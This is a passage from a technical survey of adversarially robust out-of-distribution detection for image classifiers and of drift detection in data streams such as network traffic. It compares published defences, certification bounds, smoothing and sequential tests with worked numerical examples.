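| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 94.59% |
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 | 92.97% |
| Attacked ID images, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 93.35% |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 93.89% |

ALOE barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. With ODIN, its FPR95 under attack was 41.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on CIFAR-100, so the AUROCs do not imply a usable threshold on CIFAR-100. An attack budget of 4/255 reduced the CIFAR-10 AUROC to 0.788 and raised FPR95 to 78.5%.

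The attack was adaptive for MSP but less so for the headline figures, because it ignored ODIN's temperature and its nudge to the input.

### A hardened classifier is not enough

The third row of the table suggests that adding a post-hoc detector to a classifier already trained to resist attacks helps only partly. It also lowers the clean AUROC.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, examined the clean-data side of this trade-off on a larger scale. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD data sets. Most of the versions less accurate than the standard one (76.2%) were adversarially trained, and among all these less accurate versions, AUROC tended to fall with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), so a more accurate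 classifier isn't generally a better basis for detection.

How much adversarial training harms detection depends on the detection score. Krumpl and colleagues note that such training compresses the gaps between logits. When classifier accuracy was low, the AUROC of MSP rose steeply with accuracy, while that of the nearest-neighbour distance rose only modestly. The pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either did alone, so anyone who switches to a hardened classifier should choose the detector again. The study used only unattacked images, so it measures how much hardening harms detection on those images but not how much it helps under attack.

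Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) tested the benefit of adversarial training directly in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. They used CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and attacked both sets of images at 8/255. On a standard classifier, the attack lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.879 to 0.000 and that of the Mahalanobis score from 0.885 to 0.043. On an adversarially trained classifier, MSP fell from 0.793 to 0.160 and Mahalanobis from 0.814 to 0.256. Adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by seven to nine points, and both detectors were still much worse than chance under attack.

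### Features that return to rest

Mirzaei and Mathis's own defence, AROS, does without outlier images. They build it in four steps:

1. Train a classifier adversarially on ID images and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draw samples from it, keeping only those in regions of very low density. These serve as fake outliers.
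3. Feed real and fake features into a neural ordinary differential equation. This layer treats a feature vector as the starting point z(0) of a moving system, with dz/dt = h(z), and outputs the position at a later time.
4. Train h and a two-class output layer to tell real features from fake ones. The probability of the "fake" class is the OOD score.

The aim is for a perturbed feature vector to end up where it would have gone without the perturbation. A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0, because a system that starts there stays there. By a theorem of Lyapunov, small displacements from z* shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of h at z* (its matrix of partial derivatives) has a negative real part. This holds if each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A Jacobian with rows (−3, 1) and (1,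 −3) meets this condition. Its eigenvalues are −2 and −4, so any small displacement shrinks to at most e⁻², or about 14%, of its size in one unit of time.

The training loss adds penalties meant to push the Jacobian towards this form. (The published penalty on the diagonal would push the entries the wrong way, presumably because its sign is a misprint.) This does not certify the detector, because the penalties apply to training features, and the Jacobian need not have this form at a new input. The theorem also covers only displacements that are "small enough", without giving a size, and a change of 8/255 to the image may move the features a long way before they reach the stable part of the network.

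The case for AROS is therefore empirical. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the final OOD score through the whole network, using PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, and then two stronger standard attacks, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack. They tested four earlier defences in the same way. ATOM is a 2021 successor to ALOE that selects its outliers more carefully, ATD is the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed, and RODEO uses both extra outliers and CLIP. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD, a budget of 8/255 and both groups under attack, the AUROCs were:

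| Defence | Clean | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.323 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 |

This comparison uses the same attack, budget and data throughout, but the underlying networks differ. ALOE scores 0.161 here, down from 0.927 in its own paper, because the budget is eight times as large and the unfamiliar images are much closer to the familiar ones. AROS also held up at a fixed threshold, where PGD raised its FPR95 from 39.3% to 45.2%. With the roles of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 reversed, its AUROC fell from 0.743 to 0.670.

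Almost all of this robustness depends on the stability penalties. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced them with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else, the attacked AUROC dropped from 0.801 to 0.176. The theory predicts this drop, but the penalties might also have raised the score by hindering the attack. A layer that shrinks displacements shrinks gradients by the same factor, and an attack that follows gradients can stall if they become too small to compute accurately. AutoAttack normally includes one attack that needs no gradients, and AROS still had an AUROC of 0.789 under it, which is some evidence that the robustness is real.

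### A defence against sharp losses

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, start from a different problem. Adversarial training tends to produce a sharp loss surface, on which a slight change to the network's weights raises the loss a great deal, and they argue that this spoils the features a detector relies on. Their method, SaGD, minimises the worst loss in a small region around the current weights:

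minimise over θ: max of L(θ + η) over all weight changes η with ‖η‖ ≤ ρ

Here η perturbs the weights, while a separate attack called Jitter perturbs the training images. The published version measures weight changes along a curved surface instead of in a straight line. The loss L combines cross-entropy with terms that gather each class into a tight cluster on a sphere and in hyperbolic space. Training needs no outliers, and the detector scores each input by its nearest-neighbour distance.

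On CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD data sets, SaGD had an AUROC of 0.958 on clean images and 0.947 under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The score under attack is much better than that of AROS at the same nominal budget, but the attacks were not equivalent. Li and colleagues took theirs from TorchAttacks, a toolbox of attacks on classifiers. The same PGD left an undefended Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.736, whereas the attacks that Azizmalayeri and colleagues aimed at the Mahalanobis score at 8/255 pushed its AUROC below 0.5 in every case. On CIFAR-100, PGD raised SaGD's AUROC from 0.873 to 0.881. An effective attack on a detector should never do that, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

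These results show that SaGD tolerates images altered to fool a classifier, but they don't test it against an adaptive attacker. The sharpness step, for which SaGD is named, contributes less than the Jitter training. Without the sharpness step, the AUROC under PGD was still 0.947, and FPR95 rose only from 28.7% to 30.9%. Without the Jitter training, the AUROC fell to 0.787.

### Bounding every perturbation at once

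Testing a detector with an attack on the right score can still overestimate its robustness. ACET is a defence that trains the network to keep its confidence low on outliers even after an attacker has tried to raise it. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked ACET with 500 steps of an improved PGD and several restarts. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, it kept an AUROC of 0.880 at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 colour levels). A year later, the same three researchers retrained ACET on a different network with different outliers, attacked it with a wider set of methods at the same budget, and got 0.046. The change of network may explain part of the drop, since they found that ACET's training sometimes produces almost no robustness.

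Defences trained on outliers are especially hard to test. An unfamiliar image may switch off every unit in some layer, which makes the gradient exactly zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. The detector then looks robust because the attack cannot make progress. A mathematical upper bound on the confidence avoids this problem because it holds even if no one can find the worst perturbation.

Interval bound propagation computes such a bound by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take one ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

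u = max(0, 2·x₁ − 3·x₂ + 0.5)

At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 is 0.3, and so is the output. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Because x₁ has a positive weight and x₂ a negative one, the sum is largest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.3, at 2·0.6 − 3·0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. It is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.5, at 2·0.4 − 3·0.5 + 0.5 = −0.2. After the ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.8. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and so on up to the logits.

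The interval is exact for a single unit but becomes too wide over several layers, because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. For example, if a second unit computes the same thing as u, their difference is always zero, but subtracting one interval from the other gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. This error accumulates with depth, so the method works best in shallow networks trained to keep the intervals narrow.

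### GOOD and ProoD

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), the method that Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced, applies these intervals to the confidence, which is another name for MSP. For each pair of classes k and l, it computes an upper bound U_kl on the difference f_k − f_l over the whole neighbourhood of an input. Then

confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / [exp(−U_k1) + … + exp(−U_kK)]

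with U_kk = 0. With ten classes, if every other bound equals 1, no perturbation can raise the confidence above 1/(1 + 9·e⁻¹), or 23%. If every other bound equals 5, the limit is 94%, which is useless. Training therefore minimises the usual cross-entropy on ID images plus log(M²/2 + 1) on outliers, where M is the largest U_kl. The logarithm is there because M can start out orders of magnitude larger than the other term.

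The trained network's confidence on one picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class, was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for every altered version within 0.01 of the original, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues summarised a whole test set by replacing the confidence of each OOD image with its upper bound and computing the AUROC against clean ID images. The true AUROC under the worst attack lies between this guaranteed value and the value after any actual attack.

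The results depend heavily on the task. With house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 at a budget of 0.03, and accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with normal training. With handwritten digits as ID and letters as OOD, the clean AUROC was 0.990, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033 at a budget of 0.3. The best attack lowered the AUROC to 0.538, so the true worst case could be anywhere between those two values. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.542 at a budget of 0.01, and the clean AUROC was 0.700, down from 0.843 with normal training.

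The outlier pool caused part of that last loss. It still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and training a network to have low confidence on some pictures of horses lowers its confidence on all of them. A variant called GOOD₈₀ applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds. This restored the clean AUROC to 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed value to 0.423. Accuracy was 90.1% with or without this change, the same as when that network is trained normally. A standard ResNet-18 is about five points more accurate, but its depth would make the intervals too loose.

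Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed that penalty by splitting the job between two networks. Their method, ProoD, has a small five-layer discriminator that estimates q(x), the probability that x is ID, and an ordinary deep classifier that assumes x is ID and gives class probabilities p(y|x, ID). The combined output is

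p(y|x) = q(x) · p(y|x, ID) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Because p(y|x, ID) cannot exceed 1, the confidence is at most q(x)·(K − 1)/K + 1/K, so only the discriminator's output q(x) needs a certificate. If interval bounds show that q stays below 0.3 throughout a neighbourhood, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.37, even if the attacker completely controls the classifier's output. Outlier exposure already makes the classifier unsure on unattacked outliers, so the weak discriminator does little harm there.

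The designer can choose how much weight to give the discriminator. By itself, it had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.656 against house numbers, but a clean AUROC of only 0.726. Meinke and colleagues shifted its output by a constant that multiplies the odds in favour of ID by about 20. This weakened the guarantee but made clean performance almost normal. The next table shows their comparison with CIFAR-10 as ID, house numbers as OOD, a budget of 0.01 and an attack on the OOD images only. They retrained all the earlier defences with the same set of outliers.

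| Method | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0.000 | none |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 0.944 | 0.241 | none |
| ACET | 93.43% | 0.993 | 0.046 | none |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

The attacks were adaptive, directly optimising the final score from several kinds of starting point, including a reduced-contrast version of the image. One of them used no gradients. For ProoD, the values in the last two columns differ by less than one point, so a better attack could lower its AUROC by no more than that. GOOD₈₀ did better against these attacks but has a weaker guarantee, so these results don't establish which of the two would do better against a perfect attacker.

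A guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is a large improvement on 0.000, but it is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With CIFAR-100 as ID, ProoD's guarantees fell to between 0.09 and 0.23. They were higher when the ID data were larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, at 0.575 with flowers as OOD and 0.674 with aircraft. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including ProoD, gives a useful bound on FPR95 under attack. An operator who sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs therefore has no meaningful guarantee about how many attacked OOD inputs the detector will catch.

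Another limitation of GOOD and ProoD is that their bounds cover only OOD inputs that an attacker makes look familiar, not ID inputs that an attacker makes look foreign. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out ID inputs because robustness on ID data usually reduces accuracy. The results for GOOD and ProoD therefore can't be compared directly with those for ALOE or AROS, which were tested under attacks on both ID and OOD inputs.

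ProoD's second guarantee concerns inputs far from the training data, where standard ReLU networks tend to become more confident. ProoD forces the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, and under a mild condition its confidence then falls towards 1/K, for K classes, as the input grows without limit. This has little practical effect on images, because pixel values are bounded, but it could matter for network flows, whose sizes and durations can keep growing. Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD only on images.

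### Smoothing at test time

Adversarial training and certification both require a new network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the classifier as it is and change how the detector scores an input. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each and computes an existing score, such as MSP or energy, for every copy. It then takes the median m of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation d, which is the median distance of the scores from m. The final score is

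s(x) = min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/d)

where S₉₅ is the value that 95% of held-out ID inputs exceed and λ is 0.05. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.6. An input with m = 0.8 and steady scores (d = 0.02) gets 0.6 + 0.2 · 3.5 = 1.3. If its scores vary more (d = 0.1), it gets 0.6 + 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.9. An input with m = 0.5 gets 0.5 however steady it is, because some very foreign inputs have scores that are low and steady.

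The median makes it harder to exploit one precisely chosen perturbation, since the noise partly drowns it. The noise also drowns part of the image. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues varied its standard deviation (in units where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and ran 40 steps of PGD. Each attacked cell gives the AUROC after an attack on the ID images, then after an attack on the OOD images:

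| Noise | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.793 / 0.777 | 0.660 / 0.557 | 0.448 / 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.807 / 0.793 | 0.711 / 0.667 | 0.549 / 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 / 0.788 | 0.720 / 0.716 | 0.569 / 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.589 / 0.577 | 0.574 / 0.572 | 0.558 / 0.505 |

They settled on 0.1. At 8/255, the same base score without smoothing had AUROCs of 0.260 and 0.035. Smoothing therefore improved it greatly, but the smoothed score was still only slightly better than chance, with an FPR95 of about 88%. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell to about 0.44 at the same budget.

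The attacks in these tests followed the gradient of the base score and ignored the smoothing. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues tried this at 4/255 on a version with five copies, but the adaptive attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher than the simpler attack did. They attribute this to noise in the averaged gradients. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this single small test is weak evidence that no better adaptive attack exists.

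The steadiness bonus is based on the assumption that scores vary more for unfamiliar images. That was true on CIFAR-10 but not on the two larger tasks. On clean images, steadiness alone had an average AUROC of 0.344 with CIFAR-100 as ID and 0.384 with ImageNet, which means scores varied more for familiar images. On both tasks, the full method did not beat the plain median by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

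ROSS preserves the classifier's accuracy, and the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds because a graphics card can process the noisy copies together. Stoica and colleagues present it as a first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may still require adversarial training.

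## Detecting change in a stream of inputs

Smoothing, like all the defences so far, judges one input at a time, so it cannot detect a sequence that is abnormal when each item in it is normal. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car's camera that freezes and keeps sending the same picture. Each frame is an ordinary view of a road, and only the repetition shows that something is wrong. Two detectors that looked at each frame separately did poorly on this fault. Network traffic can be abnormal in the same way. One failed login is routine, but a thousand in a minute probably mean someone is guessing passwords.

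Even a small error rate also produces many errors in a stream. With a million benign flows a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 10,000 false alarms a day, and reducing that to ten would require a rate of 0.001%. Testing the stream as a whole, say once an hour, requires far fewer decisions, but false alarms still accumulate. If each hourly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of a week without one is 0.95¹⁶⁸, or about 0.02%.

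### Concept drift

Concept drift, a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), can come from either factor. If an office adopts a new video-call program, the sizes and timings of its flows change, but benign flows are still benign. This is covariate shift, a change in P(x) alone. If attackers start using a remote-access tool that only administrators used before, the same flows may now be malicious, which is a change in P(y|x). A detector that uses only inputs can detect a change in P(x) but not one in P(y|x).

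Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, distinguish local drift, which affects one part of the traffic, such as a single type of attack, from global drift, which affects all of it. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, define drift more broadly, as any chance of observing two items in a stream that come from different distributions, whether the change is sudden, gradual or recurring.

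By that definition, the daily rise and fall of traffic is drift, but no operator wants an alarm for it every evening. Hinder and colleagues had the same problem when they used pressure readings to look for leaks in a water network. Their detector flagged weekends when they compared one-day windows, but mainly found the leak when they used one-week windows.

### Comparing two windows

Most drift detectors compare a reference window of inputs with a recent one. They run a statistical test and raise an alarm when the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no drift, falls below a threshold. The reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide behind the recent window.

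For a single feature, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_ref(v) be the share of reference values that are at most v, and F_new(v) the same share for the recent window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

Suppose five reference flows last 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and five recent flows last 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds. At v = 2, the shares are 0.4 and 0, and no other value gives a larger gap, so D is 0.4. For two large windows of n values each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for windows of 100 flows and 0.019 for windows of 10,000, so with enough data the test detects differences too small to matter.

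Testing each feature separately can also miss a change. Suppose two features each take the values 0 and 1 equally often. If they always agree in the reference window and always disagree in the recent one, neither feature's distribution has changed, so neither test detects the change. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole vectors. It is the average similarity of pairs within each window minus the average similarity of pairs across the two windows. The p-value is the fraction of random shuffles of items between the windows that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

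Zha and colleagues compare windows using the features of the intrusion detection system itself. Their system, DriftXpert, needs no labels to detect drift:

1. Take the trained classifier without its last layer, and group the features of older traffic into K clusters.
2. Measure the distance from each older flow to its cluster centre. Set a limit at the mean distance plus α standard deviations.
3. Find the share of flows beyond this limit in the older traffic and in the recent traffic. The recent share divided by the older share is the outlier ratio.

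Dividing the share of outliers among a cluster's recent flows by the share among its older flows gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 suggests drift. The operator chooses how high the ratio must be to trigger an update. In one test on CIC-IDS2017, 16.0% of older flows in one cluster were outliers, compared with 73.7% of recent flows, a ratio of 4.6. Across four tests on that data set and its 2018 successor, the ratios ranged from 1.68 to 297, though the 297 is based on a single outlier among 2,696 older flows. In traffic that a large company recorded in early 2026, the share of outliers in the most affected cluster rose from 0.9% to 18.7%.

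DriftXpert therefore reacts to large changes, but these tests don't show how often it would react when nothing has changed. All four tests on public data contained drift, because Zha and colleagues split the data by distribution rather than by time. Without drift, the two shares are noisy estimates of the same number, so their ratio will exceed 1 about half the time.

Their results for individual flows show how hard it is to meet the error budget. In the local-drift test, DriftXpert had 81.1% accuracy and 84.3% average recall, but only 50.1% average precision. Zha and colleagues attribute the low precision to the rarity of changed flows. If the averages are taken over two groups, changed and unchanged flows, the figures imply that only about one in 700 flagged flows had changed.

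### Scoring a single window

A detector can also treat a short window as one input and score it in the usual way. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing scores work on time series. The researchers used 13 data sets of recordings ranging from hand movements to pen strokes, trained each network on half of the classes and treated the other half as OOD. Earlier studies often took the unfamiliar series from a different source, such as heart recordings for a network trained on brain recordings, which makes the task much easier.

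Gungor and colleagues applied eight post-hoc detectors, including MSP, ODIN, energy and the Mahalanobis score, to a one-dimensional ResNet, a transformer and an LSTM, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. Most of the detectors performed poorly. Methods that model the features of each class did best, and detection was much worse on the LSTM than on the other two networks. They also trained the ResNet on altered copies of the series, comparing seven kinds of alteration on some of the data sets. With the best kind, the average AUROC over the detectors was 0.634.

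Some of this weakness comes from the classifiers. With standard training, they correctly labelled only 73.7% of series from known classes. Some data sets are also very small. The epilepsy set has 137 training series, and the networks were trained only on those from two of its four classes. Accuracy on the known classes correlated strongly with the AUROC of the best feature-based method (0.885) but less strongly with MSP's (0.491), so better classifiers might improve feature-based detection.

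None of these scores was designed to use the order of events. CODiT, the method that Kaur and colleagues propose, does so in five steps:

1. Train a network on normal windows to recognise how someone has altered them. For video, the options are doubling the speed, shuffling the frames, reversing them, reversing only the second half, and changing nothing.
2. Apply a random alteration to the new window and measure the network's error in guessing which one it was.
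3. Rank this error against the errors on n held-out normal windows to get a p-value, which cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, with a different set of held-out windows each time.
5. Combine the p-values with Fisher's method, and reject the window if the result is below the chosen false-alarm limit.

High error from the network can reveal a frozen camera. Reversing or shuffling identical frames changes nothing, so the network cannot distinguish one alteration from another.

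Fisher's method starts from the product t of the p-values. The product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying several ordinary numbers between 0 and 1 often gives a very small one. For r independent p-values, the corrected value is

p = t · [1 + (−log t) + (−log t)²/2! + … + (−log t)^(r−1)/(r−1)!]

Four p-values of 0.1 have a product, t, of 0.0001, so −log t is 9.21. The four terms in the brackets are 1, 9.21, 42.4 and 130.2, which add up to 182.8. Multiplying by t gives a combined p-value of about 0.018, which is significant at the 5% level even though none of the four is significant alone. In their tests on simulated driving, Kaur and colleagues took one window from each of 13 held-out recordings, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14, or 0.071. They had to combine p-values to get below 5%, and they used 20.

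On simulated fog, snow and darkness, CODiT had AUROCs of 0.997, 0.967 and 0.989, but a single frame is enough to spot all three. Skidding cars are a better test of whether it uses change over time. With five p-values per window, its AUROC on skidding was 0.848 with one set of three alterations and 0.908 with all five. Kaur and colleagues also used CODiT to try to tell the walking rhythm of healthy people from that of patients with one of three neurological diseases. With windows of 16 observations, it had an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.762 for a simpler detector, but it did worse on one disease, ALS (0.686 versus 0.783). The data included only 16 healthy people, five of them in the test set.

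### What the p-values assume

One of the two assumptions behind the false-alarm limit is that the new window and the held-out windows are independent draws from the same distribution. Neighbouring windows of one recording are not independent, so Kaur and colleagues took only one window from each recording.

Fisher's formula also assumes that the p-values are independent. If four p-values of 0.1 were copies of a single result, the combined p-value should still be 0.1, but the formula would return 0.018. With four copies and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the true rate would be 14.4%. Kaur and colleagues' proof treats CODiT's p-values as independent, but this is doubtful because they all concern the same window. A normal window that is slightly unusual will tend to get low p-values from several alterations. In their check, with five p-values per window, the average false-alarm rate matched the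 limit, so the dependence may be mild in practice.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only one window. Extending it to a sequence would require a new set of held-out data for each window. Kaur and colleagues considered that too slow, so they reused the same sets and acknowledge that the false-alarm rate on a sequence could then exceed the limit.

### Tests that can run indefinitely

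A monitor that runs all day instead needs a guaranteed limit on the probability that it *ever* raises a false alarm, which conformal test martingales provide. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the idea as a bettor who gambles against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each p-value p, multiplies it by a factor such as 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Without drift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average factor is exactly 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20, so two p-values of 0.01 at the start would trigger it.

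The usual version ranks each new score among all the scores so far. Its guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same values is equally likely. Overlapping windows break this assumption. If a window of 16 observations moves forward one step at a time, neighbouring windows share 15 of them. If the score is a sum of independent errors, one for each observation, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (16 − k)/16, or 0.94 for neighbours. Successive scores therefore tend to be close in their original order, but not after shuffling.

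Overlap also lets the bettor win repeatedly on the same event, because one unusual observation appears in 16 windows in a row. If each window gets a p-value of 0.1, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.58, and 16 bets multiply it by about 1,500.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured this effect in forecasting, where a model predicts the next 96 steps and consecutive predictions share 95 of their 96 targets. They simulated streams without drift and ran the monitor 60 times with α = 0.05, so we would expect at most three false alarms. Two or three runs raised an alarm when every target had fresh noise, but 58 or 59 did when consecutive targets shared their noise, as they do in a real stream.

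Using only every 96th prediction removes the overlap, and in this simulation it restores the guarantee as long as the scores come from the true model. However, the monitor then gets one score where it used to get 96, so it may notice a real change much later. On five public streams, including electricity use and road traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs with overlapping predictions. Spacing out the predictions greatly reduced the alarms, but real streams may drift, so nobody knows which alarms were false.

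Ranking against all earlier scores also lets scores from after a change join the pool and begin to look normal, an effect that *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls test-time contamination. A fixed reference sample avoids this but makes the ranks depend on each other. For example, nine reference values divide the number line into ten gaps, and the first new value is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next value is more likely to fall there too.

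Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, work out the exact probability. If N_j of the first t − 1 new values fell into gap j, and there are n reference values, the next one falls into gap j with probability

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

In the example, the formula gives 1/10 for the first value and 2/11 for the second. The bettor wins only by predicting the gaps better than this formula, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, whatever the size of the reference sample.

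The bettor still has to choose which kind of change to bet on. One version of the test bets on values moving up or down, and cannot detect a change that only widens the distribution evenly on both sides. A second version bets on values moving towards the tails or the centre, and Kuang and Xia recommend splitting the initial wealth between the two. A small reference sample also limits what any such test can detect. If the stream has already changed when monitoring begins, the expected signal shrinks roughly in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of reference values and t is the number of observations so far. With 1,000 reference values, the signal falls to about a tenth of its initial size after 9,000 observations.

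The guarantee still assumes that the reference values and the stream are independent draws from one distribution when nothing is wrong. Network flows come in bursts, and traffic at noon differs from traffic at night, so this assumption fails even without overlapping windows. An operator could compare only similar flows, for example one randomly chosen flow per conversation at the same hour of each weekday, but would then have far fewer observations.

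### Updating the model as the stream changes

Once a monitor has found drift, operators can update the model. DriftXpert retrains its classifier on the recent traffic while keeping it close to the old version. In the company's network, the old classifier caught 89.1% of attacks in the later traffic, and the updated one caught 98.1%. The false-alarm rate on that traffic also fell, from 1.6% to 0.8%. On the earlier traffic, however, it rose from 3.3% to 19.9%. If a million benign flows of the older kind came back, the updated classifier would raise almost 200,000 false alarms.

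Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, try to keep an OOD detector stable during such updates. They build on SCONE, which trains a network on labelled ID data and an unlabelled mixture of familiar, distorted and unfamiliar inputs, and uses the energy score to separate the unfamiliar ones. Temp-SCONE adds a penalty when the network's confidence shifts between one period and the next. Let a_t be a confidence score on clean familiar data in period t, and b_t the same score on distorted familiar data. The penalty is

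w · [max(0, a_(t−1) − a_t) + max(0, b_t − b_(t−1))]

where the weight w depends on the size of the shift. The method needs labelled data from every period.

The Temp-SCONE experiments on gradual change used ten periods of CLEAR, a photograph collection, and seven periods of American school portraits spanning a century. Temp-SCONE generally classified distorted pictures more accurately than SCONE. Its effect on OOD detection was less consistent. On CLEAR, it lowered FPR95 in the later periods with a vision transformer, but results with a convolutional network were mixed.

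Another test covered abrupt change by switching from CIFAR-10 to three other image sets in turn. The table shows the convolutional network's FPR95 with random noise as the distortion, first when the unfamiliar images also changed at each step and then when they stayed the same.

| Unfamiliar images | Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | CINIC-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at each step | SCONE | 4.5% | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.8% |
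| | Temp-SCONE | 4.2% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 89.0% |
| Same at each step | SCONE | 4.2% | 45.2% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| | Temp-SCONE | 4.4% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 20.8% |

Temp-SCONE had no advantage here, which Naiknaware and colleagues expected because its penalty assumes gradual change. The jump from 4% to 96% is partly due to a harder set of unfamiliar images, since the jump was much smaller when those images stayed the same. The network also labelled only 5% of the Imagenette pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. It had not learned the new "familiar" images, so it had little basis for telling them from unfamiliar ones.

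Updating a forecaster can also hide change from a monitor that tracks its errors. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a forecaster that learned from its recent errors adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer revealed the change. The errors of an unmodified copy stayed high. Keeping such a copy for monitoring takes few resources, and in these experiments it also forecast better than the updated version in 29 of 30 comparisons that used feedback available in practice.

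### Hiding drift from a window test

All of these methods assume that the stream doesn't change in response to the detector. Hinder and colleagues identify two kinds of drift that a window test cannot detect. One, the metric attack, exploits how the test compares windows. For example, a test that checks one feature at a time misses a change in correlations, and if the test compares deep-network features, an attacker can use ordinary adversarial perturbations.

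Window attacks exploit which data the detector compares, so they work against any metric. Suppose an attacker mixes two sources, P and Q. The test compares only the average content of its windows, so it misses the drift if the share from P has the same average in both windows of every pair. The attacker can defeat two adjacent sliding windows of 100 items by repeatedly sending 50 items from P, then 50 from Q, because any 100 consecutive items contain exactly 50 of each. For other arrangements of windows, the attacker solves a set of linear equations for the share over time, one for each pair.

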